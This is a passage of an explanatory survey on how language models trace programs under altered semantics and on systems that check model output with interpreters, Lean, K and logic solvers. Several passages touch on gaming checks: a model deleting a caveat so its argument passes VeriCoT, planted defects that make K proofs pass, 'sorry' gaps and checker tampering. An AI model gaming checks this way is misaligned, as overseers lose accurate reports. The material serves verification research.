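The researchers then altered each version in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts and − adds. It also swaps multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The second replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that is rare in training data, so a model can learn what they mean only from the rules in the prompt.

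In the example loop, the swap makes the test n > 0 mean that n is less than 0. Since n starts at 3, the loop never runs, and the program ends with n = 3 and s = 0. A model that reads the symbols in the usual way out of habit would still answer n = 0 and s = 6. Jin and Rinard applied the same idea to probes to test what hidden states contain.

Such changes also occur in real code. Python lets programmers redefine + for their own data types, so adding two objects that hold 10 and 3 can legitimately give 7.

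In the benchmark's three tasks, models predict the final value of every variable, name the rules that apply to a single statement, and write a full trace with every rule and every state. All eleven models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### Final states under altered rules

The table gives the percentage of final states that five of the models each predicted correctly on 162 short programs. The researchers adapted these programs from human solutions to coding exercises. The first number in each cell is for the small-step rules and the second is for K.

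| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped operators | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 95 / 93 | 3 / 21 | 77 / 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 7 / 71 | 86 / 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 63 / 41 | 95 / 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 99 | 79 / 79 | 99 / 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 100 | 98 / 97 | 100 / 94 |

The first model in the table is a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its fall from 95% to 3% is strong evidence of habit, because it did far better with the unknown symbols. Running a program in unknown symbols requires consulting the rules, so the model must have been able to use them, but it mostly failed to do so when a symbol already had a familiar meaning.

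Reasoning step by step did not fix this. It raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, from 25% to 77% under the ordinary small-step rules, but lowered it from 5% to 2% under the swapped rules. A long derivation can apply the wrong meaning of + throughout. A checker that runs the stated rules would reject such a derivation, but one built for the ordinary language would accept it.

Trouble reading the notation probably doesn't explain the models' low scores. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, in which models matched a formal rule to its description in English or the reverse. Each question had five options, taken where possible from rules for the same operation. Most models answered nearly every question correctly, including under the altered semantics. The weakest results, from Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, were still about 80% to 90%. However,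 recognising a rule is easier than applying it many times in a row.

Another possible problem was that a rare letter can take up several tokens. The group reran the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each take one token. Its score on the small-step rules fell from 8.4% to 7.0%, so extra tokens weren't the cause, at least for that model.

### Choosing rules and writing full traces

Swapping the operators lowered scores less when a model only had to name the rules for one statement. The DeepSeek-distilled model fell from 47% to 38% with the small-step rules and from 79% to 66% with K. Some statements, such as those that declare a variable, contain no swapped operator, and a model has fewer chances to make a mistake on one statement than on a whole program.

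Full traces were much harder. Only four of the eleven models got any trace completely right, although the test used just the short human-written programs, whose runs typically take about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, writing perfect traces with the small-step rules for 32% of the programs under the ordinary meanings and 35% under either alteration. With K, it scored 25% in all three conditions.

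Gemini correctly predicted 99% of the final states for the same programs under the ordinary small-step rules, so its answers were usually right even when its traces contained an error. Learned habits about what operators mean can't explain this, because changing those meanings didn't lower its trace scores.

The scoring explains part of the gap. A trace counts as correct only if every state and every rule number is right, so longer traces are more likely to fail. At 94.5% accuracy per step, a model would get about 32% of 20-step traces right. In some of the errors, the model may also have performed the right operation but given the number of a neighbouring rule.

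### Predicting whether a program breaks a rule

In a later study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (September 2026), Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models the same language and rules but asked for much shorter answers. The models had to say whether a program would run successfully and, if not, name the rule it violates. For each of 491 valid programs, the researchers made five invalid copies. One divides by zero, one takes the remainder of a division by zero, one uses an undeclared variable, and two have a "break" or "continue" instruction outside a loop.

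They tested only open models. These are the percentages for the three strongest, with the small-step rules:

| Model | Programs | Ordinary | Swapped | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | Human-written | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | Machine-generated | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Human-written | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Machine-generated | 76 | 51 | 52 |
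| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Human-written | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Machine-generated | 77 | 44 | 29 |

Random guessing would score about 18%. On longer programs, most errors were invalid programs labeled as valid. For instance, these made up 695 of the DeepSeek-distilled model's 822 errors on programs that a language model had translated from C++.

Across all the models, the median loss on the human-written programs was 32 percentage points with unknown symbols and 19 with swapped operators. In PLSemanticsBench, swapped operators did more harm. The two studies asked for different things, so these results may not conflict with the idea that habit is the main problem.

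Of the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning the swap changes. Under the swapped rules, a program divides by writing the multiplication sign, and a model that reads it as multiplication will miss a division by zero. A model that missed all of these cases and got everything else right would score 83%, not far above the 78% scored by two models in the table. The unknown symbols also replace the words "break" and "continue", and Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on the two errors involving those words.

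The study therefore gives some further evidence that models follow learned habits. It gives clearer evidence that they have trouble working with symbols they know only from a definition, even when the symbols have no earlier meaning to interfere.

Marinov and colleagues also found a kind of labelling error that could lower the trace scores. In a five-line program that takes a remainder after division by zero, the DeepSeek-distilled model identified the problem and reasoned correctly, but the scoring counted its answer as a failure because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

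### Habit, program length and lost state

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main counterexample to the claim that language models rely on habit. Its final-state scores on all three sets of programs in PLSemanticsBench show how well it handled the swap and where it no longer did. Lengths are medians, and scores are listed as before, with the small-step rules first and K second.

| Programs | Lines of code | Steps in a run | Ordinary | Swapped | Unknown symbols |
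|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 | 20 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 97 | 100 / 94 |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 180 | 94 / 94 | 87 / 85 | 93 / 91 |
| Machine-generated | 794 | 190 | 69 / 69 | 39 / 26 | 47 / 49 |

On short programs, Gemini set aside the operators' usual meanings almost perfectly. This rules out the strongest version of the habit explanation, that language models can't follow rules that contradict their training. The habit seems to return on more demanding programs, since swapping the meanings lowered Gemini's score by at most 3 points on the human-written programs but by 30 to 43 on the machine-generated ones. Unknown symbols also lowered its score on the machine-generated programs by 20 to 22 points, so part of the loss probably comes from having to look up so many meanings, whether or not old ones interfere.

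Habit can't account for the drop from about 99% to 69% under the ordinary rules, and the length of the run doesn't explain it well either. Gemini scored 94% on the translated programs and 69% on the machine-generated ones, though both take about the same number of steps. The machine-generated programs have more than seven times as many lines, typically nest conditionals seven deep and loops six deep, and have far more dependencies between variables. This probably makes it harder to find the right line and the right values.

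Thimmaiah and colleagues found that the best predictor of failure on the human-written programs was usually how deeply the executed loops were nested. On the machine-generated programs, it was mostly the number of assignments executed. These measures tend to rise together, so the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects.

Models also make mistakes tracking individual values, and one wrong value is enough to make a final state wrong. On the machine-generated programs with the ordinary small-step rules, Gemini got an average of 95% of a program's variables right, but it got every variable right in only 69% of programs.

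*CTE-Bench* (2026) shows how much such errors lower accuracy when a model has to build on its own earlier predictions. Models in this benchmark predict how a given change would alter the later responses of a software service that remembers past requests. In September 2026, four then-current models scored between 54% and 62% on the affected steps when they received the correct earlier responses, and between 23% and 33% when they didn't. They typically made their first error within three calls when they had to simulate the service on their own.

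This resembles Rahmani's result, in which a model did much better when given a corrected history, but the models in *CTE-Bench* still got many steps wrong with a correct history. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) is more theoretical and argues that understanding much real code requires more state tracking than current models can do. Rahmani's experiment suggests that writing down the full state after every line partly helps, although the traces become very long.

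The scores for swapped operators may understate what the models of late 2026 can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to perfect on short programs, and newer models would probably also do better on long ones. In March 2026, however, leading models still struggled badly with unfamiliar languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) gave them 80 programming problems, and they solved all of them in Python or JavaScript but at most 11% in five obscure languages such as Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight different symbols. That test involved writing code instead of tracing it, and some of the languages are difficult by design, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap.

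## Having the model write a program or proof that a machine checks

A model that loses its place in a long trace can leave execution to an interpreter, which runs the program exactly. The model still has to propose something worth running or checking, which an interpreter can't do. An interpreter runs a proposed program, a solver tests whether the program meets a proposed specification, and a proof checker verifies every step of a proposed proof. Two early methods, Program-Aided Language Models and Program of Thoughts, established this pattern in 2022 and 2023 by having models write short programs for mathematical problems and leaving the calculation to an interpreter.

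### Programs that compute the answer

*SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) applies this pattern to competition mathematics. It prompts the model to write a single Python script using SymPy, a library for exact algebra that keeps √2 as √2 instead of rounding it to 1.414. The script declares the unknowns and their conditions (for example, that x is a positive integer), solves the problem, and substitutes the solutions back into the original equations. It also contains assertions, lines that stop the run if a condition fails. The extended version, SymCode+, gives the model the error message from any failed run and two or three attempts to repair the script.

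The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The first number in each cell is the best result among three methods that reason in prose, and the second is SymCode+'s result.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.4 / 68.8 | 36.8 / 36.8 | 23.3 / 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4 / 91.4 | 68.0 / 80.0 | 51.7 / 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.4 / 93.2 | 24.8 / 38.4 | 11.6 / 21.6 |

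The gains are mostly on the two harder sets, though the AIME set has only 60 problems, so GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain there amounts to eight problems. The largest gain in the study is GPT-5-nano's on OlympiadBench, which is 16.8 points over ordinary step-by-step prose but 12 points over the best prose method.

Exact algebra seems to matter most. GPT-5-nano solved 58.5% of the AIME problems without the repair loop and the assertions. When it also had to use ordinary numerical libraries instead of SymPy, it solved 48.3%, fewer than with the best prose method. This second result is also the closest the study comes to comparing its method with the older program-writing methods, which it left out of its main tests.

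The kinds of mistakes changed too. When GPT-5-nano reasoned in prose, 41% of its errors on AIME were arithmetic slips and 34% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56% of its errors came from misreading the problem and 31% from using SymPy incorrectly. Assertions are unlikely to catch a misreading, because the model writes them from the same mistaken understanding of the problem.

### One run or every input

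An ordinary run tests a program on only one input, so a script can be right for 3 and wrong for 4. This doesn't matter if someone only needs the answer for 3, but a program that people will reuse needs a proof that it is correct for every input.

In Lean, someone can state that for every whole number n, the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A finite proof by induction covers every n by showing that the formula is true for 0 and that whenever it is true for a whole number k, it is also true for k + 1. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and its kernel, the small program that checks them, accepts the theorem only if every step follows the rules.

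An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", and the file will still compile. However, Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the gap shows up there as an extra axiom. Anyone checking a model's proof should therefore compile the file and look at this list.

### Leaving the numbers to an engine

Proofs with many numbers are hard for a model to write directly. One wrong number can invalidate the whole proof, so small error rates compound, as they do over a long execution path.

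*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, October 2026) doesn't let the model write any proof text. The model has only 135 million parameters, and at each step it just chooses one of 194 operations and the values to apply it to. A symbolic engine carries out the operation in exact arithmetic, then returns the new state of the problem and a certificate recording a check that the step was legitimate. When the model signals that it has finished, a compiler builds a Lean proof by filling templates with the engine's numbers, and Lean checks the proof.

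One of their examples is an inequality in six variables:

```
v² + 2u² + 2w² + z² − 2yv + y² + 2x²
   + 4v − 12u − 4w − 4z − 4y − 8x + 57  ≥  −7
```

The model's strategy is to remove squares from the expression, since a square is never negative. After moving the −7 to the left side, the engine removes these five terms in turn:

```
(y − v − 2)²,   2(w − 1)²,   2(u − 3)²,   (z − 2)²,   2(x − 2)²
```

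This leaves 28, so the left side is a sum of squares plus a positive number, and the inequality follows. For each square removed, the engine confirms that the square and the remainder add up to the previous expression.

The system proved 191 of 218 test problems. An earlier version, which proved 117, made its first mistake at the final step in all 101 failures. At that step the model must classify the number left over, but the state it received was one step out of date and didn't include that number. Giving the model the current state accounted for the whole improvement.

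DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model about 50 times larger, proved 18 of the same problems, but it had no engine or compiler and had to write every number itself. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the division of labour than for any difference between the two models. The test also favoured SCOPE because Zhou and Li generated the problems from families that SCOPE's operations cover, and supplied them in a structured form instead of English. On Lean-Workbook, a public collection, the full pipeline with an extended list of operations proved 60% of the 3,536 problems that could be graded.

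### Agents that write K specifications and proofs

SCOPE starts from a formal statement. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes agents that instead start from an English request and have to produce the program, the specification and the proof. The paper uses HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python programming tasks.

The agent first writes a Python function, which separate software translates into K's notation. The agent then writes claims about what the function does for all permitted inputs, and K's prover tests them in the same way as the claim about the example loop. This leaves some mathematical facts, and the solver Z3 handles those that suit it. Another tool exports the rest to Lean as theorems, and the agent writes proofs for Lean to check. The agents needed 212 such theorems across 72 of the tasks. Finally,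 a fresh session of the model audits the whole package.

The trust boundary of such a system is the list of parts that must be right for the conclusion to hold. Here it has five:

| Trusted part | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Source translation | K's version of the program behaves like the Python original. |
| Language semantics | The rules match Python. An early rule gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, where Python gives −2. |
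| K and its link to the solver | The prover applies the rules correctly and sends Z3 the right formulas. |
| Lemma translation | The theorem in Lean states the fact that the K proof needs, including details such as how division treats negative numbers. |
| Lean's kernel and permitted axioms | The kernel accepts only valid proofs, and the axioms don't contradict each other. |

Even if the model that wrote the proof makes mistakes or is deceptive, the conclusion holds as long as these five parts are correct and the model added no unjustified rules. The second condition matters because K also accepts extra rules meant to help complete a proof. Zhai and colleagues built 12 pairs of packages, each with one sound package and one with a planted defect, and K proved the claims in all 24. In one defective package, an added rule skipped an incorrect function body and asserted the required result.

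Auditing is meant to catch this. GPT-5.6 Sol found 10 of the 12 defects at the first attempt. It found the other two when the researchers repeated runs that had failed for lack of server capacity. It also accepted all 12 sound packages. But the sample is small, and an auditor's verdict is a model's judgement rather than a proof.

The same caution applies to the headline result that all 164 HumanEval packages passed. The final verdicts came from AI audits, after repairs to two packages, and the group had developed its procedures on these same tasks. The K proofs also establish only partial correctness, meaning that the result is right if the program finishes, so a program that runs forever would satisfy any such claim.

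In a second experiment, agents had to write claims about 31 programs in a small language and get K to prove them. Some runs swapped the meanings of familiar operators, as in the altered languages of PLSemanticsBench. Without special guidance, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 86% of attempts under the ordinary meanings and 59% under the swapped ones. The model probably still made errors out of habit, but a claim based on the wrong meaning of + usually fails in the prover, so software can discard it and keep an attempt that succeeds. With four attempts per program, the agents succeeded at least once on 24 of the 31 programs under the swapped meanings.

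### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest case for machine-checked output is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. He found it with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers.

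The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such code that had appeared nine days earlier. First, the formal statement has to be right. This one was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. Second, the code has to compile, and dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. Third, the theorem at the end has to be the intended statement, which two independent tools confirmed. Fourth, the proof has to be valid, and several proof checkers accepted it.

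Using several checkers matters because Lean's own kernel is software and has had bugs, including at least one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy containing only the proof, because Lean source files can run their own code, which might tamper with a checker.

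Sutherland (2026) logged many of these runs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof has 175,187 modules and depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. A checker written in Rust accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three minutes.

Acceptance by the checkers establishes that the stated theorem is proved, but not how the proof was found. They would have accepted the same file if the model had found the argument by blind search. We know how it was found only from Alpöge's own account. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports that he listed 20 steps over about six weeks and described choosing the direction and the analogies to explore, until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

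Acceptance by the checker also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. The ordinary-language version of the argument is more than 250,000 pages long, and no human has read all of it. Alpöge acknowledges presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### When the paper and the proof differ

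A formal proof does not have to follow the argument that a model wrote for human readers. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026. According to the company's statement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and only then the model wrote the Lean versions.

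OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, includes a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is secure, but Lean didn't check the argument in the paper.

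In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It later withdrew three of them because of a sign error, and according to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. But Lean code alone doesn't establish a paper's main claim. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and sometimes it covers only intermediate results.

### Why nobody has to trust the model

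Finding a proof usually means searching an enormous number of possibilities, while checking one means following a single path. In SCOPE, each step offers 194 operations and 352 values, so there are more than 10²⁴ possible chains of just five steps. Checking a proposed five-step chain takes five operations and one run of Lean. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person and a model worked for weeks to produce a proof that one computer could check in minutes.

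Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing resources. Compiling Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. But the resources needed don't depend on how hard the proof was to find, and the same checker can be used for stronger models.

The other advantage, which K's small proof checker also offered, is that people can trust the verdict without trusting whatever produced the file. They only have to examine closely the statement being proved and its definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, that was a few lines that relied on a library people already trusted.

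### Proofs attached to other outputs

Some developers want the same arrangement for ordinary AI products, with each output accompanied by a proof the recipient can check. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) counts a certificate as valid if Lean's kernel accepts it and it depends only on the three standard axioms and a declared list of further assumptions. Some of those assumptions are judgements by a language model. For example, a certificate can prove that evidence covers 82.3% of the claims in an answer, but only if a model has correctly judged which claims the evidence supports.

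Koomullil also tested certificates for actions by an AI agent. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and the software permits it only if Lean can confirm that certain conditions hold. In a test environment, this blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. Lean checked the conditions correctly, but a person had to come up with them, and they didn't cover the other third of the unsafe actions.

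Many questions don't reduce to a calculation. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, had GPT-4o-mini write the steps of its solutions without any intermediate values, then gave a second system only those steps, without the question. The second system combined a language model with conventional tools, so this was less strict than a formal check. It recovered 98% of the correct answers to school arithmetic problems and 95% of those to questions about what a program outputs. For questions that required facts from several documents, it recovered 39%, because the steps didn't contain the facts.

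## Translating written reasoning into logic and checking each step

Models write most of their arguments in prose. A question about a tax rule or a medical abstract often involves no program to run or theorem to state. Software can still check the argument by translating each sentence into logic and having a solver test whether it follows from the sentences before it. The main difficulty is that people leave out many of the premises an argument depends on, so the checking system has to supply them, usually from another language model.

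### Three steps through VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use first-order logic, which has names for things, their properties and their relations, plus "for all" and "there exists". Their system, VeriCoT, keeps a list of accepted statements, which starts empty. It handles each step of an argument as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it fails after several attempts, VeriCoT labels the step untranslatable.
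2. The solver Z3 tests whether the accepted statements rule the formula out. If they do, the step is contradictory.
3. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the accepted statements. If it does, the step joins the list.
4. If neither is the case, a model proposes premises from the question, the documents or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with the list. If the step now follows, it passes. Otherwise, it is unsupported.

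An argument passes only if every step does. In one of the group's examples, shortened here from four steps to three, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. According to the text, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. A document gives the rule that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

| Step | Formula | Premise supplied | Source of the premise |
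|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005, livesWith(charlie, bob), parent(bob, charlie) | The same statement | Question |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | For all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) | Common sense |
| 3. So Charlie qualifies. | qualifies(charlie) | For all x, if age(x, 2023) < 21 and x lives with a parent, then qualifies(x) | Document |

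Step 2 needs a word for age, so the model adds one to the vocabulary. Z3 treats "age" as a name with no connection to birth years, so it can make step 1 true and step 2 false, for instance by setting Charlie's age in 2023 to 40. It can also make both true, so step 2 neither follows from step 1 nor contradicts it.

The model then adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Charlie is therefore at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, and Z3 can no longer find a counterexample. The step passes only because of this premise, which appears in neither the question nor the document. Step 3 then follows from the document's rule, because anyone who is at most 18 is under 21.

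### Premises that make a step pass

The premise about age is true, but Z3 could not verify that. Suppose step 2 had been that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction, but the premise in the table doesn't produce one, since a person can be both at most 15 and at most 18. The step would be unsupported, and VeriCoT would prompt the model for another premise. Suppose the model then proposed that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year minus 3. That premise is false, but the step would pass because the premise implies it and doesn't conflict with anything on the list.

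In an optional check, a language model judges each premise. In the group's tests, the model accepted 93% of the common-sense premises for biomedical questions, 91% for logic puzzles and 84% for tax law. It also judged that 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the question or documents came from them.

When Feng and colleagues turned off the part of the system that supplies premises, the share of arguments that passed fell from 45% to 3% on the logic puzzles and from 15% to under 1% on tax law.

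A premise added by the model can also make a step fail. One argument was that certain pores in cell membranes could let large drug molecules through. According to the source, the pores pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and the model added the common-sense premise that all such drugs are heavier. Z3 correctly reported a contradiction. The argument may well have been flawed, but the verdict depended on that added premise.

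### Steps that do not fit the logic

VeriCoT's logic cannot express that something might be true. In one tax argument, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT labelled the step untranslatable. After receiving this feedback, the model deleted the step, and the shorter argument passed. The conclusion didn't depend on the step, but a reader might have wanted the warning. Training models to pass such checks could teach them to leave out caveats.

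VeriCoT's labels can also mislead. In a puzzle about animals, a model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything. The second claim is false because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT labeled the step unsupported instead of contradictory because the sentence about the rabbit wasn't on its list of accepted statements. The model's final answer was correct and didn't depend on the false claim.

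### What a pass predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on arguments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last row of this table follows from the other three, and all figures are percentages:

| | Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Tax law (SARA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers that were correct | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Arguments that passed | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
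| Correct answers among arguments that passed | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Correct answers among arguments that failed | 61 | 80 | 79 |

The third row, which the group calls precision, measures whether the answers were right, not whether the steps were valid. On the logic puzzles, passing was a strong sign of a correct answer. On the biomedical questions, 84% of the arguments that passed had correct answers, compared with 80% of those that failed. Only about 86 biomedical arguments passed, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

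On tax law, VeriCoT's 87% precision applies only to the arguments that passed its check, which were fewer than one in six. About five-sixths of the correct answers came with an argument that failed. Because most of the arguments it rejects lead to correct answers, VeriCoT is of limited use for finding wrong answers in tax law.

Unsupported steps were the most common reason for failure. When the model could revise its failed arguments, the share that passed rose to 60% on the puzzles, 33% on the biomedical questions and 25% on tax law. The share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points on each, so revision mostly made the arguments easier to verify. Newer models would probably translate more steps and supply better premises.

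Arguments that pass the check seem to be somewhat better training material. A small Qwen model solved 51.1% of the logic puzzles after training on arguments that had passed, compared with 47.3% after training on a random selection.

### Two translations of one argument

When a step fails, the error may be in the reasoning or in its translation. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to tell these apart by having a model translate each argument twice into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model first translates the steps directly. It then restates each step more strictly, to expose hidden assumptions, and translates the restatement.

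If one version of the benefits rule requires an age below 21 and the other an age of at most 21, a step about someone aged exactly 21 would pass in one version and fail in the other, which suggests a translation error. SymDiag compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two versions. It also makes harmless changes, such as renaming a variable, to see whether the failure disappears. If the translation seems to be at fault, the model translates the text again. Otherwise, SymDiag checks each step and reports evidence for any failure, such as a counterexample or a missing premise.

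Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 hand-checked arguments from mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The task was to separate sound arguments, those with a correct answer and no defective step, from the rest. SymDiag's F1 score, which combines how many cases a method finds with how often its verdicts are right, was 70.7 out of 100. It scored higher than checking the final answer, asking a language model to judge, and two systems that score reasoning. Removing the step-by-step checks lowered the score most, but removing the comparison of translations also lowered it considerably.

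On the first attempt, 53.4% of cases passed, 20.1% had a translation error and 5.5% failed when the program ran. After several rounds of correction, 81.4% passed and those two problems had almost disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from checks of the logic. The count of translation errors covers mistakes in Prolog syntax, not programs that run properly but misstate the argument. The same model writes both versions, so it can misread a sentence the same way twice.

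### Giving each step a type

Some steps are calculations that software can run. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates arguments into a format with four types of step: assume, compute, deduce and conclude. A compute step must contain an expression and its claimed result, such as x = 2 × 15 and x = 30, so that software can redo the calculation. A deduce step names its premises and a rule of inference, and a language model judges whether the claim follows. VeryTrace also checks constraints after every step, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a blocked square.

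One model call extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone, so that the argument doesn't influence the premises. The next call translates the argument and is instructed to add any further assumptions the argument uses. Extracting the premises first makes it harder to drop an inconvenient constraint, but convenient assumptions can still enter with the argument, so another model call has to catch them.

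The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking solved. In Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method, the model writes questions to check its own draft. VeryTrace allowed up to five rounds of checking and repair.

| Method | AIME 2025 mathematics | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
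| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, so VeryTrace's gain there amounts to two problems. Its clearest advantage was in planning, where software could check many calculations and constraints. Software handled 81% of the computation checks on AIME and 62% to 71% in planning, but only 3% on the questions about family relationships. A language model handled the rest, which helps explain why VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification on those questions.

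When Zhong and colleagues replaced all the mechanical checks with a model's judgement, the AIME score fell to 83.3%, and success on the largest planning problems fell from 82% to 77%. In a separate test on school arithmetic, the full VeryTrace checker accepted 9.7% of faulty arguments and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. A pass from VeryTrace is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass from Lean.

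Perrier (2025), in *TYPED CHAIN-OF-THOUGHT*, treats the whole argument as a typed program. The idea comes from the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type. Perrier's version is much simpler and covers arithmetic with units. One problem asks how many raspberries are on a bush with 6 clusters of 20 and 67 single berries. GPT-5 writes two operations:

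```
6 × 20 = 120      [count]
120 + 67 = 187    [count]
```

The checker confirms that each operation receives the right types and that a chain of operations connects the given numbers to the answer. It would reject a program that added dollars to berries. But 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 has the right types at every step, because all three numbers are counts. The type check doesn't test whether the operations fit the question.

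Perrier's certificates also allow invalid steps. The strict version requires at least 80% of the steps to satisfy their rules, and the relaxed version requires only 30%. On 199 school arithmetic problems, runs that earned a strict certificate gave the right answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for those that didn't. Only 56.3% of the problems had a run with a strict certificate, and 70.4% had one with a relaxed certificate. The accuracy figures need some caution because the reported total is 1,200 runs, while three runs per problem would give 597.

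With relaxed certificates, the method solved 69.8% of the problems, compared with 19.6% when GPT-5 gave only an answer. The same method without type checking solved 41.2%, which is a fairer comparison because it separates the benefit of checking types from the benefit of writing out steps. Perrier estimates that complete typing is possible for only 40% to 60% of reasoning, because much of it relies on implicit steps and common sense. Perrier also acknowledges that a well-typed program may not be what produced the model's answer.

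### Checking before the next step

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next, because a mistake in an early step can spoil all the later ones. The model lists the step's premises, explanation and conclusion separately. GPT-4o-mini translates them for Z3 and judges whether the premises come from the question or are acceptable common sense. If the combined score is too low, the model receives the reasons and rewrites the step. After two failed retries, *LogicTrack* keeps the best-scoring attempt, so a finished argument can still contain steps that failed.

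Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. These are the average percentages for three of the models, without and with LogicTrack:

| Model | Correct answers | Verified steps | Correct answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 / 78.5 | 62.7 / 81.0 | 21.5 / 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 / 56.8 | 58.3 / 81.3 | 9.2 / 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 / 81.1 | 37.3 / 45.2 | 19.4 / 27.3 |

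The unverified steps include those that GPT-4o-mini couldn't translate and those that Z3 refuted or couldn't decide. The share of steps with a usable translation is therefore at least as high as the share verified. Even with LogicTrack, more than half of Gemini's steps remained unverified.

The share of verified steps increased much more than the share of correct answers, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. On LogiQA, a set of reading problems that require logic, GPT-4o-mini's unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, while its correct answers fell from 62% to 55%.

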